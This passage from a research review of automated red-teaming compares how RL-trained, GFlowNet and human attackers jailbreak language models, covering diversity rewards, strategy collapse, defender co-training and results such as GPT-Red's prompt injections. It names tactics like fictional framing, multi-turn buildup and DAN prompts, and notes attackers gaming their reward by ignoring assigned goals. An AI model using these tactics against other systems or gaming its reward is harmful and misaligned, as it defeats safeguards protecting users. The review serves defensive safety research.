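$$R_{Div} = 1 - \max_{t < T} \text{sim}(p_t, p_T).$$

Here $p_T$ is the new prompt and $p_t$ is an earlier one. An exact copy earns nothing, but the comparison covers only attempts at the same goal. An attacker could still use the same five ideas in the same order for every goal.

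The researchers noticed that attackers could also raise their diversity scores by adding arbitrary text, so they reduced the reward for long prompts. The full reward multiplies all the parts:

$$R = R_{Success} \times R_{Example} \times R_{Div} \times R_{Length}.$$

Multiplication discourages the attacker from neglecting one part to do well on another. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two scores of 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25. The example term applies only to the first attempt and the diversity term only to later ones.

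### Similarity without the goal

Even with varied goals, the attacker relied on one pattern, such as asking for a satirical newspaper column about each harm. Beutel and colleagues therefore wanted the diversity reward to depend on an attack's style or tactics rather than its goal.

They take the embeddings of all the example attacks in a training batch and treat the space these vectors span as the goal part of the embedding. A standard procedure called QR decomposition gives a matrix $Q$ whose columns are perpendicular directions covering that space. The projection matrix

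$$P = Q(Q^T Q)^{-1} Q^T$$

picks out the part of any embedding $\phi(p)$ that lies in the space, and subtracting that part leaves

$$\phi_{style}(p) = \phi(p) - \phi(p)P.$$

Suppose, for example, that an embedding has four coordinates, one each for the murderer, the crossword, fiction and claimed authority. The play prompt might be $(0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)$, the crossword prompt $(0, 0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and the editor prompt $(0.8, 0, 0, 0.6)$. Removing the goal means dropping the first two coordinates.

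| Pair | What they share | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play and editor | Goal | 0.64 | 0 |
| Play and crossword | Strategy | 0.36 | 1 |

The similarities before the correction are close to the averages that Song and colleagues measured on real prompts. An attacker rewarded for raw distance gains little by changing strategy on the same goal. After the correction, the attacker earns the reward by changing strategy.

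Real embeddings don't separate style from goal this neatly. The example attacks have a style as well as a goal, so the projection can remove some of the style too. It can also leave in topics unlike any goal in the batch, so an attacker that drifts to an unrelated kind of harm might get credit for a new style.

Song and colleagues later tested how much a similar correction contributed to their own attacker. Without it, diversity among attacks on the same request fell from 0.26 to 0.22, while success on a single try rose from 67% to 71%. They used only 30 requests, with five attempts at each, so the differences are uncertain.

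### Results against GPT-4 Turbo

Beutel and colleagues trained three versions of each attacker and gave them ten attempts at each test goal. They compared their method with plain reinforcement learning, which rewarded only success and brevity, and with the curiosity reward. An attack counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation model scored the answer above 0.5. The table shows averages over all ten attempts, and higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

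| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example attack | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goal rules and example similarity | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, with repeated attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Full method, with the goal removed from similarity | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

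The untrained attacker produced varied attacks that almost never succeeded, while plain reinforcement learning produced attacks that often succeeded but varied little. The full method's attacks were nearly ten times as varied in style as those from plain reinforcement learning, but succeeded 17 percentage points less often.

The version with goal rules and example similarity already achieved more than half of that gain in style diversity. In a further test with one run per setting, most of the gain came from example similarity. The rules without it gave results fairly similar to plain reinforcement learning.

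When the researchers counted only the best of the ten attempts at each goal, plain reinforcement learning and the versions with repeated attempts both succeeded 100% of the time. As Jiang and colleagues had argued, this kind of success rate hides a lack of variety.

The comparison somewhat favours the full method. Every attacker had to make a series of attempts with feedback, but only the versions trained with repeated attempts had practised this. The researchers also made each attacker always choose its most likely next word, which makes a repetitive attacker look even more repetitive. The curiosity attacker used the reward weights from the original paper, although Hong and colleagues had warned that the best weights could depend on the model and the task.

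Results also varied greatly between runs. The curiosity attacker's success rate was 69%, plus or minus 42 percentage points, which could mean that two runs nearly always succeeded and one mostly failed. The full method's rate was 79%, plus or minus 13 points. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this variation and say their method is sensitive to how they design the reward.

### Attacks that missed their goals

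The success rates in the table do not measure whether an attack achieved its assigned goal. Under the goals' own grading rules, plain reinforcement learning succeeded 0% of the time and the curiosity attacker 1%. The version with goal rules and example similarity reached 15%, but the versions with repeated attempts reached only 3%. In 79% of attempts, the full method got GPT-4 Turbo to produce output that the moderation model flagged, but that output was usually not what the goal specified.

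For jailbreaks, the success score was the average of the rule's score and the moderation model's score, so an attack could ignore its goal and still get half the available points. The researchers found that attackers often did this. Multiplying the two scores, as they did with the other parts of the reward, would have prevented it, but might have made training harder because early attacks would have scored almost nothing.

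In the published examples, plain reinforcement learning produced the same question, about a staged crime for a film, for every goal and attempt. The full method's first attempts at two unrelated goals both used a fictional bank robbery. By the tenth attempt, it had dropped the fiction and was asking about tax fraud for one goal and computer extortion for the other. Neither was the assigned goal, so some of the method's measured style diversity may have come from changing the subject.

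The curiosity attacker's examples were strings of words joined by underscores, and nearly all began the same way. Beutel and colleagues note that these attacks scored as fairly diverse but were "fairly uniform to the human eye". This is only the researchers' impression, since nobody rated the attacks systematically. Still, it is a good reason to read a sample of the prompts before trusting a diversity score.

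The attacker followed its goals better when the rules were the only measure of success. Beutel and colleagues also trained it to write indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or other material that a model reads while working for a user. The goals were mostly harmless, such as getting the model to include a certain phrase. There is no general classifier for this task, because whether an answer is right depends on the user.

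The full method succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 32% for the version without repeated attempts and 2% for the untrained attacker. Its style diversity was 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the version without repeated attempts, a difference well within the variation between runs. In the examples, later attempts mostly changed the tone, adding slang or a friendly sign-off to much the same request. The style measure therefore seems to increase with new wording as well as new strategies.

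### Later diversity rewards

The results of more recent attackers also depend on how they are rewarded. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker trained with a diversity term. In one setup, the term slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack used in training, but raised success on other kinds and made the successful attacks more varied. With a different target and judge, the same term made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

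Song and colleagues found that the strength of the diversity reward affected how often their attacker succeeded. With a moderate weight, it succeeded on all 30 test requests within five tries. At their usual setting it succeeded on 93%, and at about twice that weight on 73%.

Their attacker's variety may also have helped it against models it had not trained on. Their attacker and the success-only attacker SEMA did about equally well on Llama 3.1 8B, the model both had trained against. When the researchers sent the same attacks to Claude Opus 4.6, their attacker succeeded on 71.0% of AdvBench requests within ten tries and SEMA on 24.4%. On GPT-5-mini, SEMA did better on AdvBench (26.9% to 20.0%) but worse on HarmBench (23.3% to 35.2%). An attacker that concentrates on what works best against one model can apparently be much less effective against another, though how much less depends on the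 new target and the requests.

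## Training a defender against a narrowing attacker

Developers can alternate between training the attacker and training the defender. The attacker learns to break the current defender, and the defender then learns to refuse those attacks. This should protect a model better than training it on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, because the attacker can adapt to each improvement. But if the attacker settles on one kind of attack, the defender gets practice against only that kind.

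In June 2026, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues reported signs of this problem in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how each compares with the group's average. They trained the attacker alone first. When both models started from scratch, the defender soon dominated, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Half of the defender's training requests were harmless, and it earned rewards for answering those helpfully.

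The next table shows how often harmful requests succeeded against the defender, Qwen2.5-7B. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame are earlier methods of training an attacker and a defender together. Shen and colleagues collected the forum jailbreaks.

| Defender's training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Forum jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
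| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO's defender matched AdvGame's on HarmBench, but forum jailbreaks succeeded against it more than twice as often. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's narrow range may explain this weakness. That is plausible, but attack success on WildJailbreak fell by three quarters, even though its disguises didn't come from their attacker either. Bullwinkel and colleagues also took the AdvGame figures from that method's own paper and did not compare how varied the two attackers were, so AdvGame's defender may have done better for some other reason.

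The attacker's strength also seems to matter. The larger attacker produced the safer defender. Skipping the attacker's initial training raised the average success rate of forum jailbreaks from 22.9% to 29.4% over three runs, but individual runs varied by about six points, so this increase is uncertain.

The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from a separate experiment in which the attacker trained against a fixed target, GPT-4.1. After 200 training steps, the attacker presented almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

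Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to make the attacker's word choice less predictable. The first was an entropy bonus on the opening words of each attack, where the strategy usually becomes clear. With the bonus, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal was 0.34 rather than 0.30, but the success rate was 73.4% rather than 83.9%. A larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. The second adjusted the training updates to keep entropy stable, but changed neither the success rate nor the embedding distance.

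With the bonus, the attacker also wrote about documentaries, training courses and security consultancies. The researchers consider these changes superficial because the attacker still places the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. This judgement depends partly on how broadly one defines a strategy, since a crime novel and a consultant's claim of expertise might be separate entries in a more detailed list.

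### How much variety the attacker lost

That experiment did not measure the attacker before training, so it could not show how much variety the attacker had lost. Tava later ran a similar experiment that included this measurement, with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and the smaller Phi-4-mini as the defender.

Each round had two attacker updates and one defender update. For an attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 goals from AdvBench. The reward $r_i$ was 1 if attack $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. The learning signal was essentially

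$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four attacks succeed, each success gets a signal of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the signal is zero. Every success for a goal counts equally, so the attacker gets nothing extra for finding a new strategy. The penalty for moving away from the base model had a weight of 0.005, a quarter of the weakest penalty in the earlier worked example.

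Each round then trained the defender to prefer refusals over harmful answers for up to 64 successful attacks, and normal answers over refusals for up to 32 harmless requests.

Tava measured the attacker's variety with Attack Diversity Retention (ADR). Let $d_b(u)$ be the average embedding distance between attacks on goal $b$ after $u$ attacker updates. The attacker writes eight attacks on each goal, and

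$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 over 24 updates, which gives an ADR of 0.60. Differences between goals do not affect the measure.

The next table gives the results of the planned checks, for which the attacker wrote a new set of attacks. The last column shows how often the attacker's first attack on a goal succeeded against the original defender.

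| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | Round 12, matched for length | Success before training and at round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0%, 77% |

All three attackers became much more successful while losing more than a third of their spread, but the loss was not steady. In the first run, ADR rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates. In the third, it started at 1.01 and then declined. A researcher who stopped after two updates could have concluded that training makes an attacker more varied. The cause of the early rise is unclear.

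Some of the later fall in variety comes from the attacks getting longer. Their length roughly doubled in the first and third runs, and the encoder tends to place longer attacks closer together, as it did even before training. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final loss of variety was 28% to 32% instead of 37% to 39%. This correction is incomplete because nearly all the later pairs in the first and third runs fell into the group of longest attacks, which had no upper limit on length. Length is still unlikely to be the main cause, because attacks in the second run grew by only 16% and that run lost at least as much variety as the others.

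### The shift towards fiction

Tava also had a program label each successful attack with the closest of seven strategy descriptions. Before training, none of the 20 successes used a hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments. In the last three updates, 63% of 5,616 successes did. Requests for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 65% of successes to 16%. The shift towards hypothetical framings resembles the drift towards crime novels in the earlier experiment, although the models and rewards differed.

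The three attackers ended up relying on hypothetical framing to different degrees. At the last update, it accounted for 79% of successes in the first run and 32% in the third, where three other strategies accounted for between 17% and 30% each. The two runs still had almost the same ADR (0.64 and 0.62), so an attacker that relies mainly on one strategy can score about the same as one that uses four. The strategy labels are only a rough check, because the program assigned them with the same encoder that it used for ADR.

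The experiment was small, with three runs and 26 test goals, one of which lacked enough valid attacks for the comparison. Stopping when it did was also not part of the original plan. Tava decided to stop partly for budget reasons, after seeing that ADR was clearly below 0.75 in all three runs. Since ADR fluctuated (in the first run it rose back from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates), stopping at a low point could exaggerate the loss. The spread of the larger set of attacks on the 96 training goals fell similarly, to between 66% and 69% of its initial value.

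Tava did not test the trained defender on attacks unlike those it had trained on. It set aside 208 AdvBench goals and 172 HarmBench goals for final tests but never ran them. The only check on the trained defender was whether it refused more harmless requests, and it refused at most two more out of 56. So the experiment shows that the attacker narrowed, but not that this harmed the defender.

The defender fell behind even the attacker it was trained against. The attacker's typical success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. When an existing strategy works increasingly well, there is little training pressure to find a new one.

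### When the defender keeps changing

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, found that training an attacker against a changing defender can keep its attacks varied. They trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, and penalised the attacker for repeating earlier successes. They then removed the penalty, stopped training the other two models, or did both.

The diversity score is 1 minus the average of two similarity measures, self-BLEU and the cosine between embeddings. The weaker target in the table is a small version of Nvidia's Nemotron.

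| Attacker's training | Diversity | Success on weaker target | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing defender and judge, with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Changing defender and judge, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Attacker trained alone, with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker trained alone, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker trained alone without a penalty wrote almost the same prompt every time. It had the highest success rate on the weaker target and almost never succeeded on Llama. The changing defender and judge preserved more variety than the penalty did, probably because an attack stops earning rewards once the defender learns to refuse it.

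Tava's attacker also faced a changing defender, but its attacks still narrowed. One explanation is that the defender learned too slowly to make the old attacks fail. Another is that Tan and colleagues gave their attacker examples of nine attack techniques and rewarded it for success against several models, while Tava left the choice of strategy entirely to the attacker. The two results may not conflict, however. Tan and colleagues did not compare their trained attackers' diversity with that of the untrained one, so even their diversity score of 0.514 could be a decline.

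The *TriPlay-RL* defender became safer during training, and the success rate of attacks on its largest version fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. But the experiments in the table compared attackers, so they don't show whether the more varied attacker caused the improvement.

### Strategy collapse

Attackers can narrow even when they aren't trained themselves. *STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "strategy collapse" for the tendency of automated jailbreaking methods to return to a few familiar patterns, such as role play. The paper attributes this to the conflict between exploring new strategies and exploiting those that already work.

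The STAR paper's main evidence is a comparison of 500 strategies from its own method with 500 from AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies as it attacks. The average distance between strategy embeddings was 0.513 for STAR and 0.315 for AutoDAN-Turbo. The average distance from a strategy to its nearest neighbours was 0.355 for STAR and 0.135 for AutoDAN-Turbo, so AutoDAN-Turbo's list contained many more near-duplicates.

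Other measures showed much smaller differences. On a grid dividing the embedding space, AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies occupied 15.9% of the cells and STAR's occupied 17.8%. The comparison also covers only finished lists, so it shows that one list is more repetitive than the other, but not that AutoDAN-Turbo started with a wide range of strategies and then lost it, as the word "collapse" suggests.

STAR tries to prevent this narrowing by separating the invention of strategies from the writing of attacks. A language model first lists 100 known strategies. For each, the researchers find a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes a model describe that strategy when added to its internal activations. They extract the main directions along which the 100 vectors differ, then combine these directions with random weights. Adding the resulting vector makes the model describe what may be a new strategy.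 A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, turns each strategy into a prompt for a particular request. The first step is not rewarded for successful attacks, so training doesn't push it to repeat whatever works best.

This remedy still depends on the strategies it starts with. The average distance between generated strategies was 0.497 with 100 initial strategies, but only 0.178 with 20. The success rates were almost the same, at 77% and 76%, so anyone measuring only success would have missed the difference. When the researchers passed STAR's strategies through GPTFuzzer's mutation loop, success again rose while diversity fell.

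### Models trained on one attacker and tested on others

Researchers can test whether a varied attacker produces a better defender by training each copy of a model on one method's attacks and testing it on the other methods' attacks. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Active Attacks* that included generative flow networks (GFlowNets).

A GFlowNet attacker has the same ideal as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is to send each prompt in proportion to

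$$R(x) = \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is again the base model's probability of writing the prompt, and $r(x)$ is the average harmfulness of the target's answers. Training minimises

$$\big(\log \pi(x) + \log Z - \log R(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the attacker's own probability of writing the prompt and $Z$ is an estimate of the total reward over all prompts. The loss is zero when $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$.

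Yun and colleagues point out that a GFlowNet attacker, unlike one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, can learn from stored prompts, which helps prevent it from forgetting successful ones. A strategy the attacker has nearly stopped using can therefore still influence its training.

GFlowNet attackers can narrow too. In the published examples, the ordinary version kept generating prompts about how to find out where someone lives. To counter this, Yun and colleagues trained the target model at regular intervals to refuse all the successful prompts found so far, and restarted the attacker from its base model each time. The old prompts no longer earned much reward, so the restarted attacker had to find different ones. At the end, they pooled the prompts from every stage to train the final defender. The whole procedure added only 6% to the training time.

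The next table shows the average share of attacks from the various methods that each defender resisted. The figures are averages over four small models, with three runs each.

| Source of the defender's training attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| No added training | 39.6% |
| Attacker prompted with examples | 52.3% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on examples | 55.8% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
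| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with a changing target | 99.7% |

These results favour varied attackers, but the novelty reward's advantage of 1.4 points over plain reinforcement learning is smaller than the variation between runs. The GFlowNet's advantage is larger, though its results were uneven. On one of the four models, it averaged 89.7%, with a spread of 14.5 points.

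A defender that does well on average can also have a serious weakness to one source of attacks. A defender trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, which are fairly varied, still failed against 31.28% of prompts from the changing-target method. Ordinary GFlowNet prompts succeeded only 0.07% of the time against a defender trained on changing-target attacks. The paper describes this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the 31.28% failure rate is more useful than the ratio, which is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero.

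Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, improved the GFlowNet attacker in a different way. The estimate of $Z$ is often inaccurate, which can make training unstable and the attacker repetitive. They avoid it by comparing two prompts at a time:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2.$$

Both probabilities would have the same $Z$ in the denominator, so it cancels in their ratio. *Stable-GFlowNet* also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since those differences are mostly noise, and gives no reward to prompts containing very improbable text. It found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the ordinary GFlowNet, and succeeded 92% of the time. According to the paper's conference summary, a model trained to refuse these attacks also became substantially more robust to attacks from other methods.

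### Variety, difficulty and amount of data

The training attacks in these comparisons differ in more than variety. Prompts found late in the changing-target search had to work on a model that already refused the earlier ones, so they may be harder as well as different. Yun and colleagues also keep only prompts that score above a threshold, so a more successful attacker can supply more training data. A cleaner test would use the same number of attacks with less variety, a comparison missing from the Rainbow Teaming and WildJailbreak experiments. The nearest evidence so far comes from Dabas and colleagues, who conclude that covering more attack skills helps in a way that adding more data does not.

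The kind of variety matters too. The attackers in *Active Attacks* choose their own subjects, and many of the published prompts are plain questions with no disguise. The ordinary GFlowNet concentrated on privacy, while the changing-target version also found prompts about violence and hatred. The defender trained against the changing-target version may have done well because it had seen more kinds of harm. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model trained on many disguises can resist a new one, which is what a developer worried about templates needs to know.

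A developer could also leave the attacker narrow and broaden the defender's training data directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding jailbreaks from outside sources to their defender's training attacks, though they have not tested this. The WildJailbreak experiments give some reason to expect this to help if the developer also includes harmless requests disguised in the same ways.

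## Human testers and defences that passed automated tests

Developers often judge a defence by how rarely automated attacks get past it. In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues checked whether defences that did well on such tests also held up against people, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The team was mainly from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models for their developers.

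The study covered four defences, all applied to Llama 3 8B. RR and the commercial system CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model to behave safely even while training disturbs those activations. DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

Nearly all the testers had red-teamed at least three leading language models before release. They used a chat window and could not see the model's weights or output probabilities. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, one tester had up to 30 minutes to get an answer. If the model gave only a partial answer, a second tester started from scratch. A reviewer checked each apparent success, and a third tester could try if the reviewer rejected it. GPT-4o made the final check and rejected 6% to 12% of the conversations that reviewers had approved.

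The six automated attacks were AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR, GCG and AutoPrompt (which both use gradients), and Zero-Shot, in which a language model writes attacks without examples. An automated attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o and one person both agreed that it was, a slightly less strict standard than the one for human testers.

| Defence | Best automated attack | All automated attacks together | Human testers |
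|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, which covered only three of the six attacks and may have used a different system prompt.

The third column shows union coverage, the share of requests broken by at least one of the six attacks. On DERTA, this was almost twice the share broken by the best single attack, so the attacks must have succeeded on fairly different requests. On RR and LAT, combining the attacks added only three or four points. A developer who ran all six would have thought the two defences were about equally strong, but the human testers broke LAT on 57 more requests than RR.

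The testers labelled each success with one main tactic from a list of seven that Scale AI had developed in its commercial work. Across the four defences, 33% of the 685 successes were direct requests, 24% hid the request among harmless text or symbols, and 22% led up to it through turns that looked innocent. The remaining 21% used one of the other four tactics: a fictional or urgent framing, a required output format, getting the model to repeat or expand on a harmful statement, or supplying an input designed to produce a particular response. Nearly half of the direct requests came from a single defence. The single labels don't show when testers combined tactics, but many successes evidently involved a plain request at some point in the conversation.

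The researchers ran a second, smaller test on a model from which they had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Human testers recovered the answers to 22 of 43 questions, and the six automated attacks together recovered 11. This time the testers had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours in total.

After removing sensitive material, the team published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset.

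### Explanations for the gap

Most of the human attacks took several turns, and the testers were experts who could spend half an hour on a request and choose how random the model's answers were. Li and colleagues warn against treating the human and automated results as a one-to-one comparison. They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that works over several turns, because its code was not yet available.

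Allowing more conversation turns can by itself greatly increase an attacker's success rate. The automated attacker in *AutoAdv* succeeded 86% of the time with five turns, compared with 35% with one. In the Scale AI study, about 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn.

But an attack developed over several turns may also work in a single turn. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) merged the tester's messages from each published conversation into a single prompt, using three formats.

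| Target | Original conversation | Single prompt, lowest to highest of three formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% |

The single prompts did about as well overall as the conversations. The testers may still have needed the conversations to find out what worked, since they could use a partial answer to decide what to try next. The new formats could also have helped by disguising the requests, and none of these targets had the defences that the testers had faced. Ha and colleagues ran each model only once, and for their headline figures they took the best of the three formats for each conversation, so the single prompts had three chances to succeed.

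Another explanation is that the automated attacks were weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker directly against circuit breakers, the method behind RR, and it succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. This attacker had advantages the human testers lacked, including access to the target's output probabilities and a description of the defence. Still, RR's 8.3% clearly reflected the weakness of those six attacks, run at their default settings, more than the limits of automated testing. The team broke 12 defences in all, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero.

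I would therefore not credit the human advantage to strategic variety on this evidence.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Even comparisons between automated attacks can be badly misleading when the conditions differ. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five multi-turn attacks, first giving each its original budget and judge. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges with the target and three retries per turn, and counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table gives the results on GPT-4o.

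| Attack | Original budget and judge | Equal budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo went from fourth place to first, and FITD lost most of its apparent success.

A fair test of people against programs would give both the same target and requests, the same number of turns and messages, the same information about the defence, and the same judge. Effort is harder to equalise. Nasr and colleagues point out that a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, which doesn't make it a worse attacker if it takes less time overall. Skill matters too, because an open competition attracts many beginners, and their average result is a poor guide to what an expert could do.

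Testing the effect of variety would take a further experiment. One group of testers could use a single tactic throughout while an equally skilled group chose its tactics freely. Both groups would have the same time and number of turns. Li and colleagues suggest restricting testers to one turn, which would measure the effect of conversation rather than variety.

The nearest evidence comes from automated attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared repeated random runs of Crescendo's single strategy with runs of XTeaming, which used a different strategy each time. They kept the rest of the attack the same. Crescendo succeeded sooner, but the two eventually reached similar success rates. A long list of strategies is apparently not needed to jailbreak a model on most requests. But a developer could still learn more from XTeaming's runs about the different ways a model fails.

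### What 48 students tried

Human testers can also be narrow. *Guarding the Guardrails* draws on a challenge in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva 7B, a model trained on Italian and English. Their nine tasks included getting it to reveal a hidden word, give harmful information or show bias. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled the 1,364 conversations by hand, often marking several techniques in one conversation, and counted 185 as successful.

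| Family | How it works | Conversations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or an invented or harmless-looking setting | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets another instruction against the safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses argument, emotion or pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
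| Data poisoning | Builds up misleading or harmful context during the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding | Changes the form of the text | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority or a special mode | 100 | 11.0% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 6.4% |
| Ready-made triggers | Uses text that automated searches had found earlier | 51 | 23.5% |

The students relied heavily on two families, and the most popular one wasn't the most successful. The differences between the seven families are small, though, and the labels overlap. The tasks also varied in difficulty, so a technique could look effective simply because students used it on an easier task, such as getting round an arbitrary restriction, where the success rate was 48%.

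No student had invented the attacks with the highest success rate. Students also reused DAN prompts that had first spread on forums years earlier, and these succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations. Hiring human testers does not guarantee new attacks, at least when the testers are students who have only two hours.

Giarrusso and colleagues also used the taxonomy to help GPT-5 recognise jailbreak attempts. GPT-5 detected 78.0% of 91 successful attacks when its instructions included the list of techniques, compared with 65.9% when they did not. All 91 conversations were attacks, so the test could not show whether the list also caused more false alarms.

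### Human and automated testers since 2025

More recent comparisons do not consistently favour people. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 30 security challenges on Crucible, a site run by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

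Users chose their own method rather than being assigned one, and more skilled or determined people may have been more likely to write a script. The classification also counted sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so anyone who gave up after a few messages counted against the manual approach. More than half of the automated cases also included manual sessions, so many of these users were combining the two.

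Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attackers more directly, using prompt injections instead of jailbreaks. More than 500 people entered their competition, which offered cash prizes. The automated attacker was an evolutionary search based on MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind Rainbow Teaming. At least one person succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

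Much of that gap comes from pooling the participants. If 200 people each had an independent 2% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. The search ran only once per scenario, though it could make up to 800 queries each time. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

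*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites a finding that the most capable language models already matched experienced human red-teamers. It also notes that people often miss strange-looking but effective inputs that gradient-based attacks can find.

By July 2026, an automated attacker had outperformed people on at least one test. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, using about as much computing power as it spends on reinforcement learning for a main GPT-5 model. They took scenarios from a public prompt injection competition and replaced the human attacks with model-written ones aimed at GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it had to write an attack without testing it. GPT-Red, which could test and revise its attacks, succeeded in far more scenarios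 than the humans had.

GPT-Red also produced a type of attack that was new to its developers, in which the injected text imitates the target's own reasoning. In early training experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to look for attacks that suited each one.

Human testers no longer lead on some prompt injection tests, but they may still lead on jailbreaks. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, which Scale AI's testers specialised in. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

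OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted all the human attacks from the competition. GPT-Red itself succeeded less than 4% of the time in the same setting. However, the researchers replayed old human attacks, so the result does not show how well the same people would do if they could adapt to the new model.

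## Whether different jailbreaks work the same way inside a model

Two jailbreak prompts that look nothing alike could still have the same effect inside a model. If a forum template and a string of gibberish both succeed by weakening the same internal signal, a developer could protect that signal and defend against attacks that nobody has written yet. Narrow attack data would then be much less of a problem, because a few examples might be enough to find the signal. If each kind of attack exploits a different weakness, the developer needs examples of each kind.

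### Activations, directions and probes

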